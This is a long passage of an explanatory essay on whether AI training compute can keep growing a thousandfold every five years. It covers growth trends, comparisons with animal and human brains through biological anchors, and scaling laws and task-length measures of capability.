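# Can neural networks keep improving a thousandfold every five years? Past growth and the limits of hardware

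## What a thousandfold gain every five years would mean

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn a task from examples. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them, as does most of what newspapers now call artificial intelligence (AI). Developers have improved them largely by making them bigger and training them on more data. Both take computation, and the amount used for the largest networks has grown about four- or fivefold a year for more than a decade. At fourfold a year, it grows about a thousandfold in five years.

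Whether growth at that pace can last depends on chips, electricity, money and physics. It also depends on which quantity is meant, because people apply "a thousandfold" to several quantities that grow at different rates.

### Parameters, training and FLOP

A neural network takes in numbers and puts out numbers. For a language model, the input is text cut into *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and the output is a probability for each token that might come next. In between, the network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, called **parameters**, and adds up the results, layer after layer. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

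A program sets the network's parameters through training. They start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. The program feeds the network some text, measures how far its predictions were from the token that really came next, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with more text until the network has processed billions or trillions of tokens.

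A single addition or multiplication in this process is a floating-point operation, or **FLOP**. **Training compute** is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. Ordinary language models need about six FLOP per parameter per training token. Two are the multiplication and addition done as the text passes through the network, and the other four are used to work backwards and find how each parameter should change. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, so by this estimate its training compute was 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps public records of AI models and hardware, lists the same figure.

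FLOP measure an amount of work, as kilometres measure a distance. Speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. According to Epoch AI, Meta trained its model Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s over 72 days. At full speed, that cluster would have done about 10²⁶ FLOP. The training run took 4 × 10²⁵, so the chips averaged about 40% of their peak speed. Chips lose much of the rest waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

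Since chips differ in speed, analysts often state computing capacity in **H100-equivalents**, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard of growth rates, the largest known AI data centre has 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, belongs to Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI (also known as xAI). If its chips ran at 40% of peak speed, as Meta's did, Colossus 2 could in theory repeat all of GPT-3's training in a little over eight minutes.

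### The arithmetic of the rate

A quantity that grows by a factor of 1,000 in five years grows each year by the fifth root of 1,000:

1,000^(1/5) = 10^0.6 ≈ 3.98

A thousandfold gain every five years is about 4x a year, or roughly one doubling every six months, since ten doublings make 1,024. At this rate, a starting figure grows a millionfold in ten years and a billionfold in fifteen.

Compounding turns modest differences in the yearly rate into very large ones over five years.

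| Growth per year | Time to double | Growth in five years | Time to reach 1,000x | Something that has grown at about this rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.37x | 26 months | 4.8x | 22 years | Transistors per chip under Moore's law (a doubling about every two years), which is slightly faster |
| 1.49x | 21 months | 7.3x | 17 years | Performance per dollar of AI chips since 2023 |
| 2.5x | 9 months | 98x | 7.5 years | Combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 |
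| 3.3x | 7 months | 391x | 5.8 years | Human genome sequencing, 2008–2015 |
| 4x | 6 months | 1,024x | 5 years | Training compute of the largest models of all kinds since 2018 |
| 5x | 5.2 months | 3,125x | 4.3 years | Training compute of the largest language models since 2020 |

Growth of 4x a year is very fast by the standards of other technologies. In Epoch AI's comparison of peak growth rates, mobile phone adoption doubled each year in the 1980s, and solar installation grew by half each year in the 2000s. Genome sequencing came closest to 4x, but at its peak rate it would still have taken nearly six years to grow a thousandfold.

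The comparison somewhat favors training compute, because the figures for phones and solar panels cover the output of whole industries, while the figure for training compute covers only the largest run, which can jump in size whenever one company decides to spend more. Growth across the AI industry is slower. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows 2.5x a year, or about a hundredfold over five years. The largest run can grow faster than the supply of chips only by using a larger share of them or running for longer.

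### Growth so far

A thousandfold gain every five years is a natural rate to extrapolate because recent growth has been close to it. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models, meaning the largest of their time, has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. Over five years, that interval compounds to between about 1,000x and 7,800x, so a thousandfold gain is at its bottom edge. Anyone who projects that rate forward is already allowing for a mild slowdown.

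One thousandfold step has already taken place. GPT-3, released in May 2020, took 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for SpaceXAI's Grok 4 of July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. That is a factor of roughly 1,700 in slightly over five years, or 4.3x a year. The dashboard, however, shows a trend of about 10,000x growth since 2020 among the five largest models. The two figures probably differ because GPT-3 was far ahead of most models of its day; a ten-thousandth of Grok 4's compute is only a sixth of GPT-3's. A trend fitted to many models is more reliable than a ratio between two, though it has problems of its own.

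Those problems show up in a longer analysis by Epoch AI, which covers models from 2010 to May 2024. For all "notable" models (highly cited, record-setting, historically important or widely used), it found growth of 4.1x a year. For frontier models, defined as those among the ten largest when they came out, growth was faster at first and then slowed to 4.2x a year after 2018. The 4.2x figure excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two programs for playing the board game Go that used most of their compute on simulated games. Including these two unusual models lowers growth since 2018 to 3.3x a year, which reduces the five-year gain from 1,300x to 391x. Epoch recommended summarising the evidence as 4x to 5x a year and acknowledged that the frontier trend is sensitive to such choices.

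Epoch also checked the rate against two later models. Starting from GPT-3, growth of 4x a year would put the largest training run at 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023, when GPT-4 appeared, and at 4 × 10²⁵ that December, when Google released Gemini Ultra. Growth of 5x a year would give 3 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵. Epoch's estimates for the two models, 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵, fall between the two projections. The test is weaker than it looks, because both models were in the data used to estimate the trend. Using only what was available before GPT-3, Epoch got rates between 3.2x and 6.9x a year, depending on which models it counted. A forecaster using those rates in mid-2020 would have projected five-year growth of anywhere from about 300x to 15,000x.

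Growth may already have slowed. In an Epoch AI podcast episode about AI in 2040, one speaker expected growth to slow within about two years and added that "we're probably not at 5x anymore". Growth of 4x a year would still produce a thousandfold gain every five years, but 2.5x a year, the pace of chip sales, would produce only about a hundredfold gain.

### Three quantities that could grow a thousandfold

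The thousandfold rate has no standard definition, and similar forecasts refer to different quantities. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and later ran the start-up Inflection AI, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2023 that developers would be training models "1,000x larger" within three years. In a 2026 post, he predicted another thousandfold increase by the end of 2028, in "effective compute". Both forecasts cover less than five years, and effective compute is harder to observe than model size.

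**Raw training compute** is the simplest reading. It is a count of operations, so a claim about it can be proved wrong. If "larger" in the 2023 forecast meant training compute, the forecast was for 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a thousand times as much as GPT-4 used. Grok 4 used about 25 times as much as GPT-4, so training runs fall short of the forecast by a factor of 40, unless some developer has done a far larger one without revealing it.

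Even a simple count of training compute needs a stated starting point. In his 2026 post, Suleyman also says that training compute for frontier models has grown a trillionfold since 2010. Epoch AI's records support this if the count starts with a small vision network from the University of Montreal, which took 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP in May 2010; Grok 4 took 1.4 trillion times as much. If it starts with a Johns Hopkins University language model from that September, which took 5.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, the growth is about nine billionfold.

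**Effective compute** is training compute multiplied by the gain from *algorithmic progress* since a chosen base year. Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance as researchers find better methods.

Suppose better methods roughly halve the compute requirement every year. After five years, each FLOP achieves what 32 did at the start. For effective compute to grow a thousandfold, raw compute then has to grow only about 32-fold, or twofold a year. If raw compute keeps growing at 4x a year, effective compute grows at 8x a year, or almost 33,000x in five years. The same five years could therefore be reported as a 1,000x gain in raw compute or a 33,000x gain in effective compute. Suleyman's post multiplies its trillion, which is raw compute, by a thousand, which is effective compute.

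Effective compute is also a hypothetical quantity, unlike raw compute, which is the number of operations that chips actually perform. It is an estimate of how much computation the base year's methods would have needed to perform as well, and it can change with the choice of base year and performance test.

When most people hear that AI will improve a thousandfold, they think of **capability**, or what a model can do. This is also the reading that most often has no definite meaning. Raw training compute grew by a factor of 1,700 between GPT-3 and Grok 4, so on the first reading the claim was true of 2020 to 2025. But we can't say whether Grok 4 was a thousand times as capable as GPT-3 without first choosing a unit of capability.

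Test scores can't measure a thousandfold gain because they stop at 100%. A model that gets 40% of the questions right can improve by a factor of 2.5 at most. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids that ceiling by combining many tests into a single scale. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, and five years at that pace would add 70 points. That gain can't be expressed as a multiple, as growth in compute can, because the scale's zero is a convention. The same is true of the Celsius scale, on which 30 degrees is not three times as hot as 10.

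People tend to describe large improvements in words rather than numbers. Training compute rose by a factor of about 10,000 from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023, and Epoch AI describes the difference as one between "rudimentary text generation" and "sophisticated problem-solving abilities". That description is informative, but it can't be used to calculate how many times better GPT-4 is.

Models can also improve when compute grows little. GPT-4 used about ten times the compute of earlier models. Epoch AI found that for nearly two years after its release in March 2023, frontier models used about as much compute as GPT-4 or less, until Grok 3 exceeded that range in early 2025. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading 2024 model from Anthropic, probably used about twice GPT-4's compute, which is six months' growth at the thousandfold rate. Models still improved during those two years, and the first "reasoning"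 models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, appeared in late 2024.

A thousandfold gain in capability has a clear meaning on some measures. One is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Minutes have a true zero, so a rise from one minute to a thousand, or about two working days, would be a thousandfold gain.

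## How to compare neural networks with animal brains

People often compare neural networks with animals to make a thousandfold gain easier to understand. Most people have some idea of how an insect, a mouse and a person differ, but hardly anyone can picture the difference between 10²³ and 10²⁶ FLOP. If today's networks are level with some animal and grow a thousandfold every five years, a short calculation gives the year they will be level with people.

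The arithmetic of comparing a neural network with a brain is easy, but it is harder to decide which property of one corresponds to which property of the other, and to know whether a network that matches a brain in that property will also match the brain's abilities.

### From a honeybee to a human

The calculation starts with a quantity that both brains and networks have. Estimating it for some animals and networks puts them all on one scale. Dividing the distance between two points on that scale by the growth rate gives the time it would take networks to grow from the lower point to the higher one.

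Analysts usually compare a network's parameters with a brain's *synapses*, the junctions across which nerve cells, or neurons, pass signals. Learning changes the strength of synapses, and parameters play a similar role in a network. A honeybee has about a million neurons and a billion (10⁹) synapses. For humans, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, uses a count of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, which is five to six *orders of magnitude* (factors of ten) more than a honeybee has. A thousandfold increase is three orders of magnitude, so two such increases would cover the gap, which would take 8 to 10 years with growth of 4x a year.

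Other quantities give other answers.

| Quantity | Honeybee | Human | Ratio | Time at 4x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10⁶ | 10¹¹ | 10⁵ | 8 years |
| Synapses | 10⁹ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | 8 to 10 years |
| Computing speed (FLOP/s) | about 10¹⁰ | about 10¹⁵ | 10⁵ | 8 years |
| Computation over a lifetime of learning (FLOP) | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10⁸ | 13 years |

The first three rows agree, but they are not independent evidence, because estimates of a brain's speed start from counts of its neurons and synapses. The time in the last row is longer mainly because people also spend far longer learning than bees do.

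The thousandfold growth rate applies to training compute, which developers use to train on more tokens as well as to add parameters. If they increase the two in step, a thousandfold gain in compute makes the network only about 32 times larger. Closing the gap of five to six orders of magnitude between parameters and synapses would then take 10 to 12 orders of magnitude more compute, or 17 to 20 years. The familiar answer of ten years is wrong because it applies the growth rate of compute to the gap in parameters.

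How networks now compare with brains also depends on which quantity is measured. GPT-3, the leading network of 2020, has 175 billion parameters, which gives it 175 times as many connections as a honeybee but 570 to 5,700 times fewer than a person. Training it took about a thirtieth of the computation a person spends on learning, while Grok 4, from 2025, took 50 times the human figure.

### How fast a computer would have to be

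Brains don't do floating-point arithmetic, so when researchers give a brain's speed in FLOP/s, they mean the speed at which a computer could do the brain's tasks equally well, given suitable software.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec made an early estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain. He started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its job is simple and robot-vision programs already did something similar. By his account, the retina detects about a million edges and movements in each image and handles ten images a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 100 × 10, or a billion, instructions per second. The whole brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so Moravec multiplied by 100,000 to get 10¹⁴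 instructions per second.

Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against chess. Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, ran at the equivalent of 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, since nobody had measured that fraction and a different guess would have supported a different estimate.

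Moravec rated a robot with 10⁸ instructions per second as equal to a housefly, at the bottom of the scale. He expected the price of hardware fast enough for humanlike robots to fall to around $1,000 in the 2020s. In his book *Robot*, published soon afterwards, he predicted lizard-like machines in 2010, mouse-like ones in 2020, monkey-like ones in 2030 and human-like ones in 2040.

Counting neurons led to a much later date. *Deep Learning* (2016), a standard textbook by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, includes a chart comparing the number of artificial neurons in well-known networks with the number of neurons in animals. The networks had doubled in size about every 2.4 years, and at that pace they would not reach the human count until at least the 2050s. That is roughly fourfold growth in five years, compared with the thousandfold growth in training compute in Epoch AI's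 records.

The most thorough estimate of the brain's speed is in Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods. The first models the brain's mechanisms. The second, like Moravec's, scales up from a part of the brain that machines can already imitate. The third derives an upper limit from the brain's energy use, and the fourth infers computation from how much information the brain moves around.

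Carlsmith trusts the mechanistic method most. In outline, it multiplies the number of synapses by how often each one receives a signal and by the FLOP needed to reproduce the signal's effect. Assuming 10¹⁴ synapses, one signal every ten seconds and 1 FLOP per signal gives 10¹³ FLOP/s. Assuming 10¹⁵ synapses, one signal a second and 100 FLOP per signal gives 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith considers that whole range plausible. He thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. He gives less weight to estimates that scale up from the retina, partly because the rest of the brain may work differently. That possibility is also the weak point in Moravec's calculation.

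On Carlsmith's central estimate, a single H100 is already fast enough to match one human brain, but he warns that a computer also needs enough memory and has to move data quickly enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. Even so, Moravec's hardware forecast held up fairly well. In 2020 Carlsmith listed an Nvidia chip, the V100, that did about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and cost roughly $10,000, ten times Moravec's target price.

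Both estimates cover only the computation needed to run a mind that has already been trained. Training it takes far more, so neither estimate gives a date for human-level AI.

### From running a brain to training one

In a report also written at Open Philanthropy, Cotra tried to bridge that gap. The report estimates how much computation it would have taken, with the methods available in 2020, to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It gives six estimates, each starting from a **biological anchor**, a quantity taken from brains or evolution.

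The lifetime anchor is the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up. The evolution anchor is Cotra's estimate of the computation performed by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, most of it by tiny worms called nematodes. The genome anchor assumes a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. Cotra gave the most weight to the other three, the neural-network anchors. They assume a network that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times Cotra's central figure for the brain, and has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

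For the neural-network anchors, the calculation is:

training FLOP = F × H × D

F is the computation the model performs per second of its own experience. H is the *effective horizon*, the number of seconds of experience that make up one useful training example. D is the number of examples the model needs, which rises with the number of parameters.

The horizon is how long a model must work before it gets feedback, which can range from a single word to the months it takes to see whether a plan worked. Cotra thought training on short horizons could be enough to automate a good deal of work, such as customer service. Other abilities might need training on long horizons, because natural selection shaped them in creatures whose generations last years.

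The compute needed for training depends heavily on H. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model needs one example per parameter. With a horizon of one second, training takes 10¹⁶ × 1 × 3 × 10¹⁴, or 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. With a horizon of one year, or about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, it takes about 10³⁸ FLOP. Cotra instead used a fitted relation between parameters and data, and got medians between 10³¹ and 10³⁸ FLOP.

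If training compute grew 4x a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, it would reach 10³¹ FLOP after about seven years and 10³⁸ after almost nineteen. That is between one and a half and four steps of 1,000x in raw training compute, with no allowance for better methods. Cotra also made assumptions about spending, chip prices and algorithms. According to *Biological Anchors*, an essay about her report by the blogger Scott Alexander, she estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

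A forecaster's simpler ranking from 2022 doesn't use horizons. It rests on the argument that a system's capability is roughly proportional to the total computation it spends learning, provided that it learns efficiently and has enough memory for its data. For a brain, that total is its computing speed multiplied by the time it spends learning, and for a network it is the training compute. The table shows part of the ranking, with GPT-4 and Grok 4 added from Epoch AI's estimates.

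| System | Computation spent on learning (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10¹¹ |
| DQN, a network that plays Atari games | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Honeybee | 10¹⁷ |
| AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Lizard | 10¹⁹ |
| AlphaGo | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| Cat | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² |
| VPT, a network that plays Minecraft | 5 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ |
| Human | 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ |

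By this estimate, AI should have matched honeybees between 2012 and 2016 and ravens between 2016 and 2024, and should match people between 2026 and 2032. The forecaster gave a 75% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person, by 2032.

The best evidence for the ladder comes from comparing networks with parts of brains. Training CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, took about as much computation as the forecaster estimates a monkey's visual cortex uses to learn, and the two do broadly similar work. Brain-imaging studies have also found that language models and the language areas of the human brain represent words in similar ways.

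The evidence from whole animals is much weaker. The forecaster used personal judgement to place DQN around the level of a bee or lizard, and VPT somewhere between a cat and a raven. No test exists that could be given to both a cat and a program that plays Minecraft. The dates for bees and ravens were also wholly or mostly in the past when the forecast was made, so they show only that the ladder can fit what had already happened.

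The qualification about efficient learning matters because a system can perform many operations without learning anything. The full table includes the computers that ran the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which had learned nothing despite performing 5 × 10²⁸ operations, more than any brain or network listed.

GPT-4 passed the human rung of the ladder in March 2023 but did not match human abilities in general. The forecaster had allowed for such a delay, expecting software to catch up a little after the hardware arrived. That is reasonable, but it makes the ladder hard to refute, because any shortfall can count as a software delay.

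### A test with bees

If equal computation gives equal ability, a network and an animal that do the same task equally well should use about the same amount. An intern at Open Philanthropy tested this in 2021 by comparing honeybees with an image classifier.

The bee data came from an experiment that Zhang and colleagues published in 2004. A bee flew into a maze and saw a sample picture on the first wall. Further in, it faced four pictures, each with a tube beside it, and only the tube at the matching picture led to sugar water. The pictures showed star-shaped flowers, circular flowers, plant stems and landscapes. Over three days, each bee went through the maze and collected its reward about 80 times.

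During training, the correct picture was always identical to the sample. The researchers then changed the test so that the correct picture was a different one from the same category, such as a second landscape when the sample was a landscape. The bees still chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They had scored about the same with identical pictures, which suggests that poor eyesight limited them more than difficulty with categories. From where they made their choice, they saw each picture at a resolution of only about 20 by 20 pixels.

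The machine was a network that Lee and colleagues built in 2019. Given one labelled example from each of five categories, it sorts new 32-by-32-pixel pictures into those categories. It got 72.8% right. The intern estimated that the bees' 60% with four choices would become about 55% with five. Other networks scored as high as 90%, but the intern picked this one because its score was the closest to the bees'.

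The network needs about 2 × 10⁷ FLOP to classify a picture. The intern estimated the bee's computation by applying Carlsmith's assumptions about human neurons to a million neurons and a billion synapses, which gives roughly 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The mushroom bodies, which handle much of a bee's learning and vision, account for about a third of that. If each decision takes five seconds, they use about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per decision, a thousand times as much as the network uses per picture.

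The factor of 1,000 is very uncertain. It assumes that the bees took five seconds to choose, which is a guess because the experimenters did not report the time. The assumptions about neurons matter even more. At the low ends of Carlsmith's ranges, the bee uses about 17 times as much computation as the network, and at the high ends about 90,000 times as much.

The comparison is also unfair to the bee. Lee and colleagues trained their network only for this task, while a bee uses the same brain to fly, judge distances, notice movement and find its way home. Its visual system probably copes with a wider range of pictures than the network. A bee may also recognise the right picture and still fly somewhere else. One reviewer guessed that these considerations justify dividing the result by about 50, which leaves a factor of 20. Bees also need far fewer examples than the network, although evolution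 may have given them a head start.

The University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI* describes a computer model, built at the university, in which bees' movements in flight shape what reaches their brains, so that very few neurons can recognise complex patterns. If real bees work this way, an estimate that counts only neurons and synapses leaves out how movement helps them recognise patterns.

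At a thousandfold improvement every five years, networks would match each animal five years sooner if they need 1,000 times less computation than brains for the same work, and about two years sooner if they need 20 times less. When the intern put the full factor into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to 2035, but the intern recommended moving it only to about 2045.

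The intern saw the result as mild support for biological anchors, because a gap of three orders of magnitude is not much larger than the uncertainty about the brain itself. I would put it more cautiously. The test could have exposed a gross error, such as a gap of ten orders of magnitude, and it didn't. But it can't show whether human-level AI needs as much computation as a brain or a thousandth of it, a difference of five years at a growth rate of 4x a year.

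### What a larger brain buys

Even if we knew exactly how much computation every brain performs, we would not know how ability rises with computation. Tests on animals suggest that the two are not proportional. *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* (2017), a blog post on hardware and AI forecasts, cites studies by Deaner and colleagues (2007) and MacLean and colleagues (2014) as evidence that scores on the best cross-species tests rise with the *logarithm* of brain size. The 2022 forecaster instead assumed that a thousand times the computation means a thousand times the capability.

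In a relationship of that kind, multiplying brain size by a fixed factor adds a fixed number of points:

score = a + b × log₁₀(brain size)

An animal with a brain ten times larger scores b points more, and one with a brain a thousand times larger scores 3b points more, whatever the starting size. If networks behaved the same way, each thousandfold increase in computation would bring the same improvement. Exponential growth in computation would then produce linear progress, like that on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

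The 2022 ladder can't show whether ability is proportional to computation or to its logarithm, because it only ranks systems, and a raven ranks above a lizard in either case. The animal tests are limited too, since their points are no more a natural unit than those of the Epoch index.

Human abilities also fit poorly on any scale of brain size. A chimpanzee's brain has a volume of roughly 275 to 500 cubic centimetres, and in one sample of 46 men the range was 1,050 to 1,500, so the human brain is about three times as large. A quantity that grows 4x a year triples in about ten months, yet a threefold difference in brain size separates chimpanzees, which use simple tools, from people, who build particle accelerators.

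Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and a prominent critic of biological forecasts, warned that AI might pass through the whole human range almost at once, even if it had taken ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee. In brain structure and evolutionary history, the distance from an average person to Einstein is tiny compared with the distance from a mouse to a chimpanzee, though people tend to imagine the two as similar.

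Katja Grace, who studies the history of AI progress, found, however, that chess programs took about fifty years to get from the level of the worst human players to that of the best. The range of human ability on a particular task can evidently be wide even if human brains are nearly identical. Yudkowsky's argument still weakens the case for using the ladder to predict dates, because equal increases in computation need not produce equal increases in ability.

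Culture may explain much of the gap between people and chimpanzees. *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* follows the anthropologist Joseph Henrich in arguing that people outdo other apes mainly because they build on one another's knowledge, and only secondarily because they have larger brains. Long-finned pilot whales fit this account, since they have about twice as many neurons in the cerebral cortex as people do but no writing, schools or tools to pass on. Language models learn from what people have written, so they receive a large share of human culture whatever their size. No animal on the ladder had that advantage, so a network's place on it is a poor guide to what the network can do.

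### How the forecasts have fared

Yudkowsky also attacked biological anchors directly, in an essay subtitled *The Trick That Never Works*. He didn't trust the anchors, and he expected a new approach to make the calculation irrelevant, just as nobody in 1900 could have worked out how to build an aeroplane by extrapolating from earlier machines. He also argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then. He therefore expected AI sooner than Cotra did.

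Six years after Cotra's report, Alexander, a blogger who had summarised it, reviewed its predictions in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He concludes that most of Cotra's assumptions held up but her date did not. Progress came largely from more computation, and companies spent about as much as she had expected. Her largest error concerned algorithmic progress. She had assumed that methods would become about 30% more efficient each year, whereas Alexander uses 200% as the actual figure. Together with smaller errors, this meant that effective compute grew 10.7x a year instead of the expected 3.6x. Over five years, that growth compounds to a 140,000-fold gain instead of a 600-fold one.

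Alexander reports that a similar model with corrected growth rates gives a date of 2030 for AGI, which he says matches current opinion. That match doesn't confirm the forecast, because 2030 hasn't arrived and the people who hold that opinion use much of the same data.

Alexander's defence of the anchors also weakens the case for them. He points out that the high and low anchors roughly cancel out, and that removing all but the most plausible one barely changes the result. But if the date depends so little on the anchors and so much on growth rates, we can learn a lot about growth rates from the corrected model's success, but little about animals. One critic of his review similarly objected that averaging several guesses helps when each is roughly right, and that the computation of ancient nematodes has no clear bearing on what a network needs.

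The size of the allowance for worse engineering is open to the same doubt. Cotra estimated that human technology was about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passes on an observation from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, that such comparisons would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they are weak evidence of how good AI methods were in 2020.

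People still disagree about whether Yudkowsky's new approach has arrived. Alexander regards the reasoning models of 2024 as a shift within the existing trend, not the kind of break from it that Yudkowsky had in mind. Alexander's critic replied that these models explain much of the recent speed-up and that Cotra's model did not account for them. A third view is that the gain is real but limited, because the extra computation for each answer soon costs more than hiring a person.

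Alexander also used recent models to check Cotra's horizons, but he looked at the length of tasks they could complete, which is different from her effective horizon. In February 2026, he wrote that models could do most tasks that take people seconds, were working their way through tasks that take hours, and were close to doing tasks that take a full day. He concluded that the anchor with a horizon of seconds was ruled out, since models had passed that point without becoming AGI. Cotra's effective horizon is how much experience goes into one training example, so a model that learns by predicting the next token has a very short horizon even if it later completes a task of several hours.

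The amount of computation used so far doesn't rule that anchor out either. If methods became three times as efficient each year, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods, which is still only about one-eightieth of Cotra's lowest neural-network median. Models trained largely on short horizons can do work lasting hours, which, if anything, supports that anchor.

The animal ladder is a worse guide to what models can do. If networks climbed it rung by rung, they would acquire an insect's skills first, then a lizard's, a cat's and a person's. But GPT-3 could write passable essays in 2020, when its parameters took up less storage than the 2022 forecaster's estimate for a cat's brain. By early 2026, models were better than people at short jobs such as writing a small app, and worse at long ones such as building a complicated software system. Neither pattern of abilities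 resembles any animal's. Grok 4's training used 250,000 times as much computation as a cat's learning, but we can't predict from that ratio whether it could learn to stalk a bird or how long an office task it can complete unaided.

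## How to turn more computation into a statement about capability

Suppose a model's score on a test rises from 50% to 99.9%. It now gets twice as many questions right and makes a five-hundredth as many mistakes, and its odds of answering a question correctly have gone from even to 999 to 1. The improvement is twofold, 500-fold or nearly a thousandfold, depending on the measure, and none of these figures is more correct than the others.

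Analysts mostly measure capability on one of three scales: how badly a model predicts text, how long a task it can complete, or how well it does on many tests combined. The same thousandfold increase in training compute looks small on one of these scales and enormous on another.

### Prediction error

Training reduces a model's prediction error, which researchers call *loss*. To measure it, they give the model text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A model that assigned a probability of 1 to every correct token would have a loss of zero, but no model can achieve that on real text, because nobody can predict a writer's every word.

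A *scaling law* is a formula that relates this error to the size of the model and the amount of training. Epoch AI built a forecasting model on one that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022, known as the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the floor, the error that would remain with unlimited computation. The other two terms make up the *reducible error*, which shrinks as the model and its training data grow. A and B are constants, and the measured exponents are α = 0.34 for parameters and β = 0.28 for data.

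Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so on a fixed budget a larger model has to make do with less data. If developers always choose the best balance between the two, reducible error falls with compute, C, according to a single exponent:

reducible error ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)) ≈ C^(−0.154)

A thousandfold increase in raw training compute then divides the reducible error by 1,000^0.154, or about 2.9. Epoch AI treated each of the two measured exponents as uncertain by about 0.05. Raising or lowering both by that amount gives a factor between 2.4 and 3.4.

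Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found a much lower compute exponent in 2020, about 0.05. With that exponent, a thousandfold increase in computation divides the error by 1,000^0.05, or about 1.4. Part of the disagreement arises because the 2020 law has no floor, so its exponent describes the whole error, which falls proportionally more slowly than the part above the floor.

The time needed to halve the reducible error depends heavily on the exponent. With an exponent of 0.154, halving it takes about 90 times the compute, or a little over three years if compute grows a thousandfold every five years. With an exponent of 0.05, it takes a million times the compute, or ten years at the same rate.

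For example, a model with a loss of 2.1 and a floor of 1.7, which is close to the floor in the Chinchilla law, has a reducible error of 0.4. A thousandfold increase in compute cuts that error to 0.28 with the lower exponent and to 0.14 with the higher one. The probability the model typically assigns to the right token (the geometric mean) rises from 12% to 14% or 16%, respectively. Unlimited compute would raise it only to 18%.

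The small fall in average error from a thousand times more computation can still bring new abilities. Most tokens are easy to predict, such as the word after "the United States of". Few words in ordinary text depend on solving an equation or following an argument, so a model can get much better at predicting those words while its average error hardly changes.

Long tasks also magnify small differences in reliability. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page on AI testing, gives the example of a model that gets each step right 95% of the time and so has only a 36% chance of completing twenty steps without a mistake. If the chance of a wrong step fell by a factor of 2.9, the model would complete all twenty 71% of the time. Its success rate on tasks of a hundred steps would rise from 0.6% to 18%, and anyone who tested it only on those tasks would see an ability where there had been almost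 none.

Mistakes on a task may not fall at the same rate as prediction error, so this is only an illustration. In this simple model, the number of steps that can be completed half the time rises only from about 14 to 40. The tasks that real models can complete have lengthened far more, partly because developers have changed how they train models as well as how much.

### Task length

METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, developed the time horizon, which rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes.

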